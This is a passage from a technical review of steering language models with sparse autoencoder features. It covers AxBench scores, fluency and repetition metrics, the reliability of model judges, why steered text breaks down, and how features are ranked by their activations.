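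ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, is the most informative comparison for SAEs. It learns one direction $w$ that has to do two jobs. The first is detection: the score of token $j$ is $\max(0, h_j \cdot w)$, where $h_j$ is the model's vector at that token. The second is steering. During training, the method edits the vector at every token to

$$h_i' = h_i + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \max(0,\, h_j \cdot w)\right) w$$

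so the size of the push is the average of the $k$ highest detection scores in the text. Training adjusts $w$ to make the example responses with the concept more probable under this edit, and penalises detection scores outside the top $k$. The penalty encourages $w$ to respond to a few tokens and not to the whole text.

After training, ReFT-r1 steers by adding a multiple of $w$ at one layer, exactly as one adds a decoder direction. It reached 0.543 with this kind of edit, so the low SAE score doesn't mean that steering along a single direction cannot work. ReFT-r1 needs labelled examples, but Wu and colleagues put the cost at only about $0.008 per concept. Training on examples was not enough by itself, since a vector trained only to make the example responses more probable scored 0.026. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning detection and steering together may be what helps.

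### How the ratings change with strength

The overall score uses only the best strength for each concept, but Wu and colleagues also plotted the average concept and instruction ratings at all strengths. For every method, the instruction rating fell steadily as the strength increased. At the earlier layers, the concept rating rose and then fell, so beyond some point stronger steering made both ratings worse. At the later layers, the concept rating rose more or less throughout, so experimenters have to trade one rating against the other over the whole range.

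ReFT-r1 had the highest concept rating at any given instruction rating, so its lead does not depend on one well-chosen steering strength. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* and found a similar trade-off. Side effects generally grew with the concept rating, and no method that edits activations achieved a higher concept rating than prompting without causing more side effects overall. They measured far more kinds of damage than AxBench, which checks only instruction following and fluency.

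Two samples from Jørgensen and Hansen show this trade-off. With a China feature amplified, the model answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for instruction, so the overall score was 0. With an alcohol feature amplified, the model correctly gave "Bonsoir" as the French for "good evening" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. That answer scored 1.5. Choosing the steering strength by overall score therefore favours a brief, irrelevant warning about alcohol over an answer that is entirely about the concept.

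### Counting concept tokens

A model judge is slow and costly when an experiment produces a great many texts. In their main experiments, Arad and colleagues worked with 6,800 features, 12 strengths and 50 prompts, which would come to about 4 million short texts if they tried every combination. They counted tokens instead. For a set of texts $S$, their measure is

$$G = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} n(s)$$

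where $n(s)$ is the number of tokens in text $s$ that appear among the top 20 on the feature's logit-lens list. The sentence "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers" has a count of 2 for a feature whose list contains "hair".

Such a count is fast and reproducible, but it is highest for broken text. At a high strength, the same feature produced "hair hair hair hair" until the text ended, with every new token adding to the count. Arad and colleagues therefore discarded strengths with an average count above 3. That limit does not catch every failure. At a high strength, a feature whose top tokens are all spellings of "primary" produced a long run of "school school school", with "primary" appearing only twice. Unless "school" was also among the 20 tokens, this text has a count of 2, the same as the sensible sentence about hair.

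The count also misses concepts expressed in other words. A description of a red suspension bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay might contain no tokens from a Golden Gate Bridge feature's list. And since the list comes from the feature's decoder direction, a high count shows that the feature promotes those tokens, which may not match the concept in its label. AxBench's judge, by contrast, compares the text with the label.

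### Perplexity and repetition

The usual cheap measure of fluency is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(s_i \mid s_{<i})\right)$$

where the probabilities come from a language model without steering. Arad and colleagues used the larger Gemma 2 model. If every token had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10. Lower values mean more predictable text, and experimenters generally take them as a sign of better text.

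Repetitive text can have a low perplexity, though, because it is easy to predict. Suppose a text is the word "hair" repeated twenty times, and the scoring model gives each of the first three a probability of 0.001 and each of the other 17 a probability of 0.95. The average of $-\ln p$ is $(3 \times 6.91 + 17 \times 0.05)/20 \approx 1.08$, so the perplexity is about 2.9, which is much better than ordinary prose with a perplexity of 10. Arad and colleagues chose a strength by dividing the token count by perplexity. If they had not limited the count, this would reward the text for both its high token count and its low perplexity.

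Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness on real output in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They steered four small and medium-sized models, in base and instruction-tuned versions, with three activation methods (none based on SAEs), and also used prompting and fine-tuning. They found perplexity an unreliable measure of fluency because it can be low for repetitive text and high for perfectly fluent text in a complex style. Wu and colleagues had similarly noticed that a repetition penalty tended to raise perplexity. Someone who judged by perplexity alone might therefore reject a setting that Louapre found to improve fluency.

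The type-token ratio, a simpler measure than perplexity, agreed more closely with the fluency ratings from Macocco and colleagues' model judge. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, so "hair" repeated twenty times scores 0.05. Twenty different, unrelated words in random order would score a perfect 1, but they would usually have a very high perplexity. Perplexity can miss repetition, which the ratio detects, so reporting both measures would catch more failures than reporting either one alone.

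### Poor labels and the advantage of prompting

Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the poor SAE result to weaknesses in Neuronpedia's labels. An inaccurate label harms the SAE method more than its competitors. Suppose Neuronpedia describes a feature as "references to academic papers", but amplifying it produces square brackets. GPT-4o mini would still write a prompt and examples about academic papers, so prompting, LoRA and difference in means would all target the concept being judged. The SAE feature would produce brackets and score 0. AxBench therefore measures the SAE and its labels together, which is a fair test for someone who wants to pick a feature from Neuronpedia and use it, but a weaker test of whether any of the SAE's features is a good direction for the concept.

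Vague labels make the task harder for every method. One of the concepts is "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", which could describe almost any sentence. When Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the Neuronpedia labels with simple topics such as "baseball", prompting improved along with SAE steering, possibly because the model understood the simpler labels better. So some of the gain from better labels has nothing to do with SAEs. But the gap between the two methods' concept ratings also mostly closed, which easier topics alone would not explain.

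The results give some support to the objection that prompting benefits from instruction training. Prompting improved by nearly half from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one, which is expected if the larger model follows instructions better. Instruction training may also make steering less effective. Macocco and colleagues found that their activation methods worked far less well on instruction-tuned models than on the base versions, and AxBench uses only instruction-tuned models. But instruction training cannot explain why SAE features did worse than difference in means and ReFT-r1, which edit the same models in the same way.

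### Doubts about the model judge

Jørgensen and Hansen read their steered texts and found several that seemed to match the concept but had a concept rating of 0. A feature labeled "training" made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth. A "Spain" feature made it write a code example with Spanish comments. A "cavalry" feature led it to explain an ambiguous sentence about a chicken by writing about a horse.

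Not all of these ratings affected the result. The drawing also had 0 for fluency and the Spanish code had 0 for instruction, so both would have scored 0 overall whatever the concept rating. The horse answer had 1 for the other two criteria, so a concept rating of 1 would have raised its overall score from 0 to 1, though it is debatable whether a horse alone counts as cavalry. The paper's randomly chosen samples include a clearer mistake. With an ornithology feature amplified, the model described Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge rated the concept 0, so this answer also scored 0 overall instead of 1.

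The AxBench paper contains doubtful ratings for one sample answer to the natural selection question. The answer describes sunshine, picnics and laughter, and never mentions natural selection. Its heading labels it irrelevant, yet it is rated 0 for the positive-sentiment concept and 2 for instruction following. The sample before it has the same concept, instruction and fluency ratings, so this may be a copying error rather than the judge's mistake.

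Larger comparisons with human raters are more reassuring about the concept rating. Macocco and colleagues rated 1,200 texts without knowing which method had produced them, then compared their ratings with those of a judge that followed AxBench's scheme. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the judge and the humans was 0.78 for concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for instruction. On 30 texts that all the raters scored, the average agreement among the humans was 0.82. Much of the disagreement about instructions came from answers that merely elaborated on the prompt, such as a dictionary-style definition in reply to "Explain a belief". The judge accepted these as fully relevant, but the humans did not.

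*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.87 between a model judge and human raters on concept ratings for 432 texts. Agreement was highest for narrow, well-defined concepts and somewhat lower for broad ones, so a judge is probably less reliable on AxBench's vaguest labels than these averages suggest. Studies also use different judges, so their scores may not be comparable. Macocco and colleagues used OLMo 2 32B, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) used Qwen2.5 32B.

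Random mistakes by the judge have little effect on the ranking of methods, because each average in AxBench rests on about 10,000 test answers (five for each of 500 concepts at four sites) and the mistakes largely cancel out. A judge that was too strict with every method would lower all the scores without changing their order. The order would change only if the judge scored some methods more generously than others. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for such a bias in a small trial with Danish bachelor students. The students tended to be more generous than GPT-4o mini on some of the ratings, but the trial found no clear sign that the judge favoured particular methods. With so few participants, it could easily have missed a moderate bias.

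The design of AxBench may bias its results against SAE features. GPT-4o mini wrote the prompts for the prompting baseline and the examples for the trained methods, and then judged the outputs. Those methods could pick up its way of expressing a concept, whereas the SAE features were learned from unlabelled text. Testing for this bias would require a judge model from a different developer to score the same answers from every method.

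## How steered text breaks down, and why

Steered text fails in four main ways:

- The text looks much as it would without steering.
- The model repeats one word or phrase.
- The concept appears but displaces what the user asked for, as in the guide to Beijing that answered a question about Alabama.
- The text is fluent but about something other than the concept in the feature's label.

The push may be too small or too large, or harmful because it is the same at every token. Its direction may overlap with other features. The feature may detect a context without producing the concept, or its label may be wrong or too broad. Experiments have measured some of these causes, while others are still conjecture:

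| Symptom | Likely causes | Measured | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible effect | Push too small; feature only detects a context | Both, for individual features | How common each one is |
| One word repeated | Push too large; same push at every token | The effect of size, including with random directions | The effect of pushing at every token |
| Concept displaces the instruction | Push too large; same push at every token | The fall in instruction ratings as strength rises | The effect of pushing at every token |
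| Fluent text about something else | Feature only detects a context; wrong or broad label; overlap | Individual cases of the first two; effects of small pushes on other features | Whether overlap changes the subject of whole texts |

When steering has no visible effect, the strength may just be too low for that prompt. In Louapre's trials, a strength that worked for one question had no obvious effect on another, so it makes sense to try several prompts and higher strengths before giving up on a feature.

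### Two loops with different explanations

Arad and colleagues steered the smaller Gemma 2 model with two features that both ended in repetition. The logit lens gives variants of "primary" for feature 9508 in layer 8, and variants of "hair" for feature 8827 in layer 22. The model continued the prompt "She saw a" as follows:

| Strength | Feature 9508 ("primary") | Feature 8827 ("hair") |
|---|---|---|
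| Low | a woman in the distance, dressed in black | the same woman, dressed in black |
| Medium | a teacher responsible for teaching her son | a girl in the crowd, whose hair was a mess |
| High | "school school school", with an occasional "primary" or "education" | "hair hair hair" |

Feature 9508 is active when the input contains the word "primary". It is in the first third of the network, so most of the layers process the vector after the push. These layers use the added direction as information about the text so far, and "school" often follows "primary". Arad and colleagues describe the output as a continuation from the word "primary". The output probably loops because the push is the same at every token. After the model writes "school", the push makes the vector at that position resemble the one for "primary" again, so "school" is again the most likely next word. Arad and colleagues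 did not test this explanation of the loop.

Feature 8827 acts near the end of the network, where few layers remain to transform its direction, so adding it raises the scores of "hair" and its variants almost directly. At a moderate strength, the context still affects which token is chosen, so "hair" appears only where it fits the sentence. At a high strength, the resulting vector points in nearly the same direction at every position, whatever the preceding words, so the same token scores highest each time.

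The pair suggests checking whether the repeated word is on the feature's logit-lens list. If it is, a lower strength may give usable text. If the word instead tends to follow the listed ones, a lower strength will probably just remove the effect, and another feature is more likely to work. Arad and colleagues count the sentence about the teacher as showing no effect. One sentence is not enough to tell whether it contains a trace of "school".

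### Pushes that are too large

During training, a model's later layers only receive vectors that its earlier layers produce. Adding a large steering vector can create a vector unlike any of these, and there is little reason to expect the later layers to handle it well. If this is why the text breaks down, adding a large enough vector in any direction should damage the text. Researchers can test this by steering with random vectors of the same length as the feature's steering vector.

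In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) added random vectors of increasing length to the base version of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini's ratings of the text's coherence stayed level while the vectors were short, then fell gradually as they got longer.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, compared random directions with real features on three instruction-tuned models. Their grid has a row for each kind of steering (one feature, several features together, or a random direction) and a column for each strength. They argue that the usual check of a label, steering with one feature at one typical strength, covers a single cell of this grid. Their six test prompts were three open questions, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", and three practical tasks: a recipe for tomato soup,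 an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a flat tyre.

They flagged an answer as broken if it had fewer than 20 characters, the same word at least six times in a row, or the same character at least 21 times in a row. They also calculated the type-token ratio of the answers and divided it by the ratio for unsteered answers to the same prompts. A result of 1 means that steering left the variety of words unchanged. In the table, the pushes within each model have roughly the same total length:

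| Model and prompts | Steering | Flagged as broken | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, all six | Random direction | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| | One feature lowered | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| | Three features lowered | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 2B, practical tasks | Random direction | 1.7% | not reported |
| | Three features raised | 58.3% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, practical tasks | Random direction | 0% | 0.90 |
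| | One feature lowered | 12.5% | 0.27 |
| | Three features lowered | 20.8% | 0.30 |

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the loss of coherence depends on the direction of the push, not its size. The Llama results support this well. A random push barely affected the answers, while a push of similar length along a feature removed about 70% of their word variety. The Gemma result also supports this, but only when they raised the three features. When they lowered them, 1 of 36 answers was broken, against 6 of 120 for random directions, so there was no sign that real features did more harm.

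On Qwen, feature directions did more harm than random ones in only one way. Lowering three features together sometimes left the outline of a recipe or procedure but filled it with invented codes, such as "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)". This happened in 7 of 72 answers. The detector for these codes flagged only 6 of 2,400 answers with random directions, and at least three of those contained ordinary phrases in brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)". By the general measures, however, random directions did about as much damage as a real feature, and they produced more answers with crude faults. A large push can therefore harm text whatever its direction, but some feature directions do much more harm than the size of the push would explain. A plausible reason is that later layers respond strongly to directions the model uses, and a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most of these, but the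 experiment did not test this.

Size also explains part of what looks like an interaction between features. Adding three perpendicular directions at the same strength produces a push $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ times as long as one of them alone. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen lowered three features by 10 each on Llama, 20.8% of the answers to practical tasks broke, while lowering one of those features by 10 broke none. But the three together made a push of length 17.9, and lowering the single feature by 17.9 broke 12.5% of the answers and reduced word variety as much as lowering all three. Size did not explain all of the damage when they raised the features instead. At the same push length, word variety was 0.42 with the three features and 0.79 with the single feature.

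They also checked whether lowering any three features would have the same result on Qwen. They tested five other groups of three, which were active on practical tasks but unrelated to the original group's philosophical vocabulary. None of the 360 answers contained the invented codes. Between 8% and 54% of the answers were broken in other ways, depending on the group, although the total push was almost the same length each time. A strength that is safe for one set of features may therefore break many answers when used on another.

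### The same push at every token

A feature is normally active at few positions. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) sampled 300 features in each of four models, leaving out those that were almost never or almost always active. On the last token of many short passages, the average feature was active only 0.9% to 1.7% of the time, depending on the model. Steering at every token therefore makes a typical feature active about 60 to 110 times as often as normal.

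A model under constant steering is likely to have trouble finishing a sentence about anything other than the steered concept. If it is steered toward a bridge while writing a soup recipe, the bridge direction is in its vector even as it writes "add", "the" and "onions", whereas a person could mention the bridge and return to the soup. The same push also has a stronger effect on the text being generated than on the prompt, because the vectors there are shorter. In Qwen, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found an average vector length of 1,577 over the prompt tokens and about 840 over the generated tokens. If the feature's direction is perpendicular to the vector, a push of 1,000 turns the longer vector by 32 degrees and the shorter one by 50.

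Constant steering is therefore a plausible cause of the breakdown, but the evidence is indirect. Both Chalnev and colleagues and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered at every token, without comparing this with steering at only some tokens. A fair test would compare steering at every token, at a random 2% of tokens, and only where the concept would fit, all at the same strength. Constant steering cannot explain every unwanted effect, though, because Duan steered at a single token and still found changes in other features.

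### Directions that overlap with other features

An SAE has far more decoder directions than the vector has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. If two of them have a cosine of 0.4, pushing by 50 along one also pushes by 20 along the other. Whether the second feature then becomes active depends on its encoder weights and its threshold, but a strong push along a direction with many close neighbours could switch on several unwanted features at once. The same can happen further along the network. For a small push of strength $\alpha$ along the decoder direction $d_i$, the change in the activation of a later feature $j$ is approximately

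$$\Delta f_j \approx \alpha\, (g_j \cdot d_i)$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of that later activation. It points in the direction in which a small change to the vector would raise feature $j$ fastest. If $d_i$ is perpendicular to $g_j$, the later feature barely moves, and the more such gradients $d_i$ overlaps with, the more features it disturbs.

Duan asked whether someone could predict these disturbances without steering. He added each feature's decoder direction at strength 1 to the last token of passages from Wikipedia, each 48 tokens long, and measured two properties of the result:

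- Stability is the average cosine between the change in next-token scores in one passage and the average change over all passages. It is 1 if steering has the same effect everywhere.
- Collateral is the number of features in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05. For comparisons between features, Duan divided this number by the size of the change in next-token scores.

Duan based the predictions only on properties he could calculate beforehand. These included how close a feature's decoder direction lies to its nearest neighbours (its crowding), the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors, which other features tend to be active at the same time, and how strongly the direction would affect the token scores if it went straight to the output. He fitted a linear regression to these properties on four fifths of the features, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every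 feature had been in a test set. He reported the rank correlation between predicted and measured values, which is 1 if the two put the features in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

For a more practical test, he used the regression to pick features with good or bad predicted side effects from a pool not used to fit it, then steered with both groups on new passages. Each group had 25 to 32 features. An asterisk marks a difference unlikely to arise by chance ($p < 0.05$). The stability values in this test use the absolute value of the cosine.

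| Model | Correlation for stability | Correlation for collateral | Stability, good vs bad group | Collateral per unit of effect, good vs bad group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.610 vs 0.538* | 3.49 vs 4.01* |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.879 vs 0.803* | 0.68 vs 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.174 vs 0.214 | 0.433 vs 0.450* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.220 vs 0.212 | 0.209 vs 0.281* |

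The regression did better on average than one that used only how often a feature is active or only how strongly it activates. A correlation of 0.6 still leaves almost two thirds of the variation in the ranks unexplained. The choice of features improved both measures only in GPT-2, the oldest of the four models. In Llama, it reduced collateral by about a quarter but didn't make the effects significantly more stable. In Gemma, the difference was tiny, and the two groups also differed slightly in the overall size of their effect.

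No single property predicted side effects best in every model. In GPT-2, the best predictor was the crowding of decoder directions, which had a correlation of 0.47 with the number of later features that moved, as the overlap explanation would suggest. In Pythia and Llama, the best single predictor was the size of the direct effect on the token scores. In Gemma, it was the length of the encoder vector, which predicted stability best. Gemma's sampled features also had much less crowded directions, with an average cosine of 0.18 to their nearest neighbours, against 0.39 in GPT-2. Overlap between decoder directions is therefore a source of side effects in at least one model, but not a general explanation for them.

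In Gemma and Llama, stability was about 0.2 even for the features in the better group, which means that the same push changed the next-token scores in largely different ways from one passage to the next. If this also holds at normal steering strengths, no short label could fully describe what such a feature does.

Duan's result may not hold for stronger pushes, because his were very small. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average vector length of 772 at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma model. Duan steered the base model at layer 12, but even if the vectors there are only a quarter as long, a push of length 1 would turn them by about 0.3 degrees. This may be one reason the Gemma results were so weak. When he doubled the strength in GPT-2, the features in the better group remained more stable, but their advantage in collateral was no longer statistically significant. He generated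 no text, so his results do not show that the method can predict which features will cause loops or change the subject.

### Features that detect a context

To find out what steering with a feature leads to, whatever its label, Chalnev and colleagues used the SAE as a measuring instrument. For each of the 16,384 features in an SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they followed three steps:

1. They generated 896 short continuations of 32 tokens with the feature's decoder direction added.
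2. They ran the finished texts through the model again and averaged the activation of every SAE feature over them.
3. They subtracted the averages for texts written without steering.

The result is a list of the features that became more or less active in the steered text. For a feature active on words about weddings, the list starts with wedding invitations and weddings, with marriage and relatives further down, as one would hope. For feature 12904, which is active on the names of months, the top of the list contains the number two, the space before a number, and various digits of a year, but no months. The feature is active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", and the year usually comes next in such dates. Steering with another feature, active on the word "say", made the feature for "hello" more active. Both are the same kind of error as "school" after "primary". Chalnev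 and colleagues picked the month example by hand, so we can't infer from it how many features behave like this.

The first feature in both lists for these misleading features is active on 45% of all tokens and has no recognisable meaning. In the month example, it rose more than three times as much as any other feature. Steering evidently changes general properties of the text as well as its subject, and these general changes may not show up in a list of readable feature labels.

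Arad and colleagues found more examples among features that are active on the words in their own logit-lens lists. A feature whose list begins with "contact" produced "lenses", one for "long" produced "term", and one for "mission" produced "statement". Someone who wants text about contact might reasonably choose the "contact" feature from its list and get text about eyesight instead. To see whether these examples reflected a pattern, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the words that steering produced and the first word on the list. This measure is positive if two words occur together more often than by chance, and negative if less often. It was significantly higher for features that respond to their own listed words than for features that don't, although they could calculate it for only 100 to 200 word pairs per model.

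Other features that detect a word had no visible effect. With a feature for "engineers", the model wrote about buying a pair of shoes, and with one for "machines", it quoted a friend who had wanted to be an architect. These samples are weak evidence that the features have no effect, because both used a steering factor of 0.2, the lowest Arad and colleagues tried. Their rule for choosing the strength depends on how many listed words appear, so if none appear at any strength, it provides no basis for choosing among strengths. Stronger steering might have led to loops like the one with "school".

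Steering can also fail at every strength. Chalnev and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 2B write about London with the relevant SAE feature, but the text never mentioned the city, even at high steering strengths. A difference-in-means direction also failed, so the problem was not specific to SAEs. The model could still be steered toward London at the same layer, since a direction they had corrected for side effects worked well there.

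### Labels that describe when a feature is active

In the steering-grid study, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen set out to show that a label can describe when a feature is active without describing what it controls. They chose questions that small models answer very uniformly, such as what fascinates the model. They ranked SAE features by how much more active they were on these answers than on recipes and technical explanations, and labelled the top features from the answers that activated them most. They labelled one Qwen feature, number 26221, "AI self-disclaimer" because it was active on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions".

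They then asked eight questions about the model's identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and generated 12 answers to each at five strengths:

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Flagged as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Word variety | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

At +500 the disclaimers disappeared, which should not have happened if the feature controlled them. The model instead wrote like a philosopher, saying it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen interpret the disclaimers and the contemplation as effects of the same direction at different strengths. But most of the contemplative answers had already begun to repeat themselves. Only 12 of the 96 both avoided repeating any five-word sequence and had a type-token ratio above 0.6, compared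 with 89 of 96 without steering.

A further test by the same researchers suggests a simpler explanation for this case: the original label may just have been a poor summary of the texts that most activated the feature. They gave those texts to two Claude Opus 4.7 labellers without the original label. Both described the feature as introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. Steering such a feature at higher strengths would be expected to produce a contemplative voice. A second labeller could therefore have corrected the original label without any steering. Steering did show how broadly the effect applied, as labellers who saw the steered answers wrote that the contemplative framing was "applied indiscriminately to any topic", including recipes and flat tyres.

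A cleaner example is Gemma's feature 3997, whose label combined AI disclaimers with comparisons between the model and humans. Lowering the feature by 200 cut the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, as expected from the label. But the model also began to speak as "we", which was not expected from the label. It did so in all 36 answers, compared with 6% before, while word variety stayed at 98% of normal. The new voice did not simply replace the disclaimers, since 61% of the answers contained both.

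Not every label fails in this way. Raising another Qwen feature, with a label about humans and artistic expression, increased the share of answers with philosophical words from 50% to 99%, and lowering it reduced the share to zero. At the highest strength, a feature for metaphysical questions almost eliminated philosophical words. This resembled the disclaimer feature's odd behavior, but the words disappeared because the text had broken down, with 89% of the answers consisting of loops or random words. A falling concept rating alone is therefore no evidence that a label is wrong.

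It is not known how common such misleading labels are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied a fixed rule to 12,000 answers covering their 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other case that held up on inspection. They attribute this to the model rather than the labels, because the steering strengths that changed Qwen's style also made it repeat itself. They haven't run the same search on Gemma or Llama, where text stays varied under stronger steering. They also based their labels on a narrow set of answers to their own prompts. Neuronpedia bases its labels on a large body of text, which might have revealed more of what a feature does.

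### Broken text that passes automatic checks

The rule selected one of the 50 features. Nouns that recurred in the texts that activated it most appeared in 45.8% of the answers without steering, but in at most 2.1% when the researchers raised the feature. The steered answers were strings such as "I, as, have, no, personal, feelings", with a comma after each word. The loop detector missed the problem because no word followed itself directly, so the feature looked as if it had switched to another style.

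The second check, the unsteered model's average surprise per token (the logarithm of perplexity), was misleading. It rose to only 1.3 times its normal value for these strings, well below the limit of twice normal, but to 6.8 times normal for the contemplative answers, some of which were fluent. A filter based on surprise would therefore have kept the commas and rejected the only real change of style the researchers had found on Qwen.

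A loop detector can also miss repeated phrases. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen raised three philosophical features on Qwen, word variety fell to 35% of normal, and every answer either repeated a run of five words or had a low type-token ratio. Yet the steering looked successful by two other measures: 89% of the answers to practical tasks contained at least one of four philosophical words, and the detector flagged none of them. On Llama, by contrast, raising a single feature by 10 made its typical vocabulary appear in 50% to 80% of the answers to each practical task, with no loss of variety. At a strength of 5, that vocabulary appeared in none of the answers.

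Word variety, too, can miss broken answers. In one of the groups of three unrelated features, 54% of the answers were broken, yet average variety was 17% higher than without steering. Very short answers may explain this, because the detector counts them as broken but they have little room to repeat words.

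## Choosing features by their activations: heuristic ranking and class separation

An SAE with 131,072 features has too many to test each one by steering. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 answers per feature, and at that rate the whole SAE would take about 52 million answers. Activations take much less computation to obtain, since one run of the model over a set of texts gives them for every feature. Researchers therefore usually start by looking for features that respond to the target concept. They either apply a simple ranking or measure how well each feature's activations separate texts with the concept from texts without it. However, steering with a feature that responds to a concept may not make the model produce that concept, and experiments have found different results on how often it does.

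### Simple rankings

The easiest way to find a feature is to search the labels. Someone who wants to steer toward baseball can look for a feature with "baseball" in its Neuronpedia label, without collecting any texts. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a paper on using SAE features as development tools, contrasts this with methods that compare a set of example texts containing the concept, $D^+$, with a set that lacks it, $D^-$.

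One could simply take the feature with the highest peak activation on $D^+$. But some features are strongly active on almost any text, and they could come out on top for every concept. Subtracting the activation on $D^-$ removes them:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} \bar f_i(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} \bar f_i(x)$$

where $\bar f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ averaged over the tokens of text $x$. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), a paper on steering different tokens by different amounts, ranks features by this difference in mean activation and takes the top $k$.

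The difference in activation frequency, $p_i^+ - p_i^-$, ignores how strong the activations are. Here $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ are the shares of texts or tokens on which the feature is active at all. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used a score of this kind to look for features that make a model refuse requests. They compared safety-related prompts with neutral text and kept the 300 features with the greatest contrast.

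The difference in mean activation has a direct connection to steering. Every activation vector is the sum of the SAE's constant vector, the active features' contributions and the reconstruction error, so the average difference between the two sets is

$$\bar x^+ - \bar x^- = \sum_i \Delta_i\, d_i + (\bar e^+ - \bar e^-)$$

The left-hand side is the difference-in-means direction, which steered somewhat better than SAE features in AxBench. If the decoder directions have length 1, $\Delta_i$ is the length of feature $i$'s contribution to this direction, so the top-ranked feature contributes the most. Peak activation and activation frequency don't measure this contribution.

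### From tokens to texts

A feature has an activation at every token, but the labels usually apply to whole texts, so each text needs a single score. Suppose one feature has an activation of 40 on one token of a 100-token text and is otherwise inactive, while another has an activation of 5 on 30 of the tokens:

| Score for the text | One strong activation | Thirty weak activations |
|---|---|---|
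| Maximum | 40 | 5 |
| Average of the three highest | 13.3 | 5 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Share of tokens where active | 1% | 30% |

Ranking features by their maximum activation favours those that respond to a particular word, while ranking them by the share of tokens on which they are active favours those that stay active throughout a text on the topic. Experiments have used both, which makes their results harder to compare.

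A single word can distort a feature's maximum activation. In *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), a feature for Portuguese reached 5.56 on one Portuguese loanword in a text that was supposed to lack the concept. Averaging the three highest activations removed the effect of this spike.

### Measures of class separation

The most common measure of separation is AUROC. If $s^+$ is the score of a random text with the concept and $s^-$ the score of a random text without it, then

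$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s^+ = s^-)$$

When both sets of scores are roughly normal, with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and standard deviations $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$, this becomes

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

Feature A might average 30 on texts with the concept and 26 on texts without it, with a standard deviation of 8 in both groups, while feature B averages 4 and 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference in means is 4 for A and 2 for B, so A ranks first by that measure. But if the activations are normally distributed, the AUROC of A is $\Phi(4/11.3) \approx 0.64$, not much better than guessing, while that of B is $\Phi(2/0.71) \approx 0.998$. A's activations vary so much within each group that a difference of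 4 in the means is little help in classifying any one text.

Ranking by means is also unreliable when activations vary widely and there are few examples. With 72 texts in each group, the standard error of A's difference is $8\sqrt{2/72} \approx 1.3$. If 16,000 features varied as much as A and none was related to the concept, about 22 of them would show a difference of 4 or more by chance.

F1 requires a threshold, above which a text counts as having the concept. If TP is the number of texts the feature correctly flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses, then

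$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on how common the concept is. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues measured F1 for the features they had chosen by label. When half the texts contained the concept, the average F1 was between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on the layer. When they added 3,600 texts without the concept, so that only about 1% of the texts contained it, the average fell to between 0.24 and 0.32.

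A measure from information theory compares only how often a feature is active. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two frequencies:

$$j_i = H(m_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_i^+) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_i^-), \qquad m_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_i^+ + p_i^-)$$

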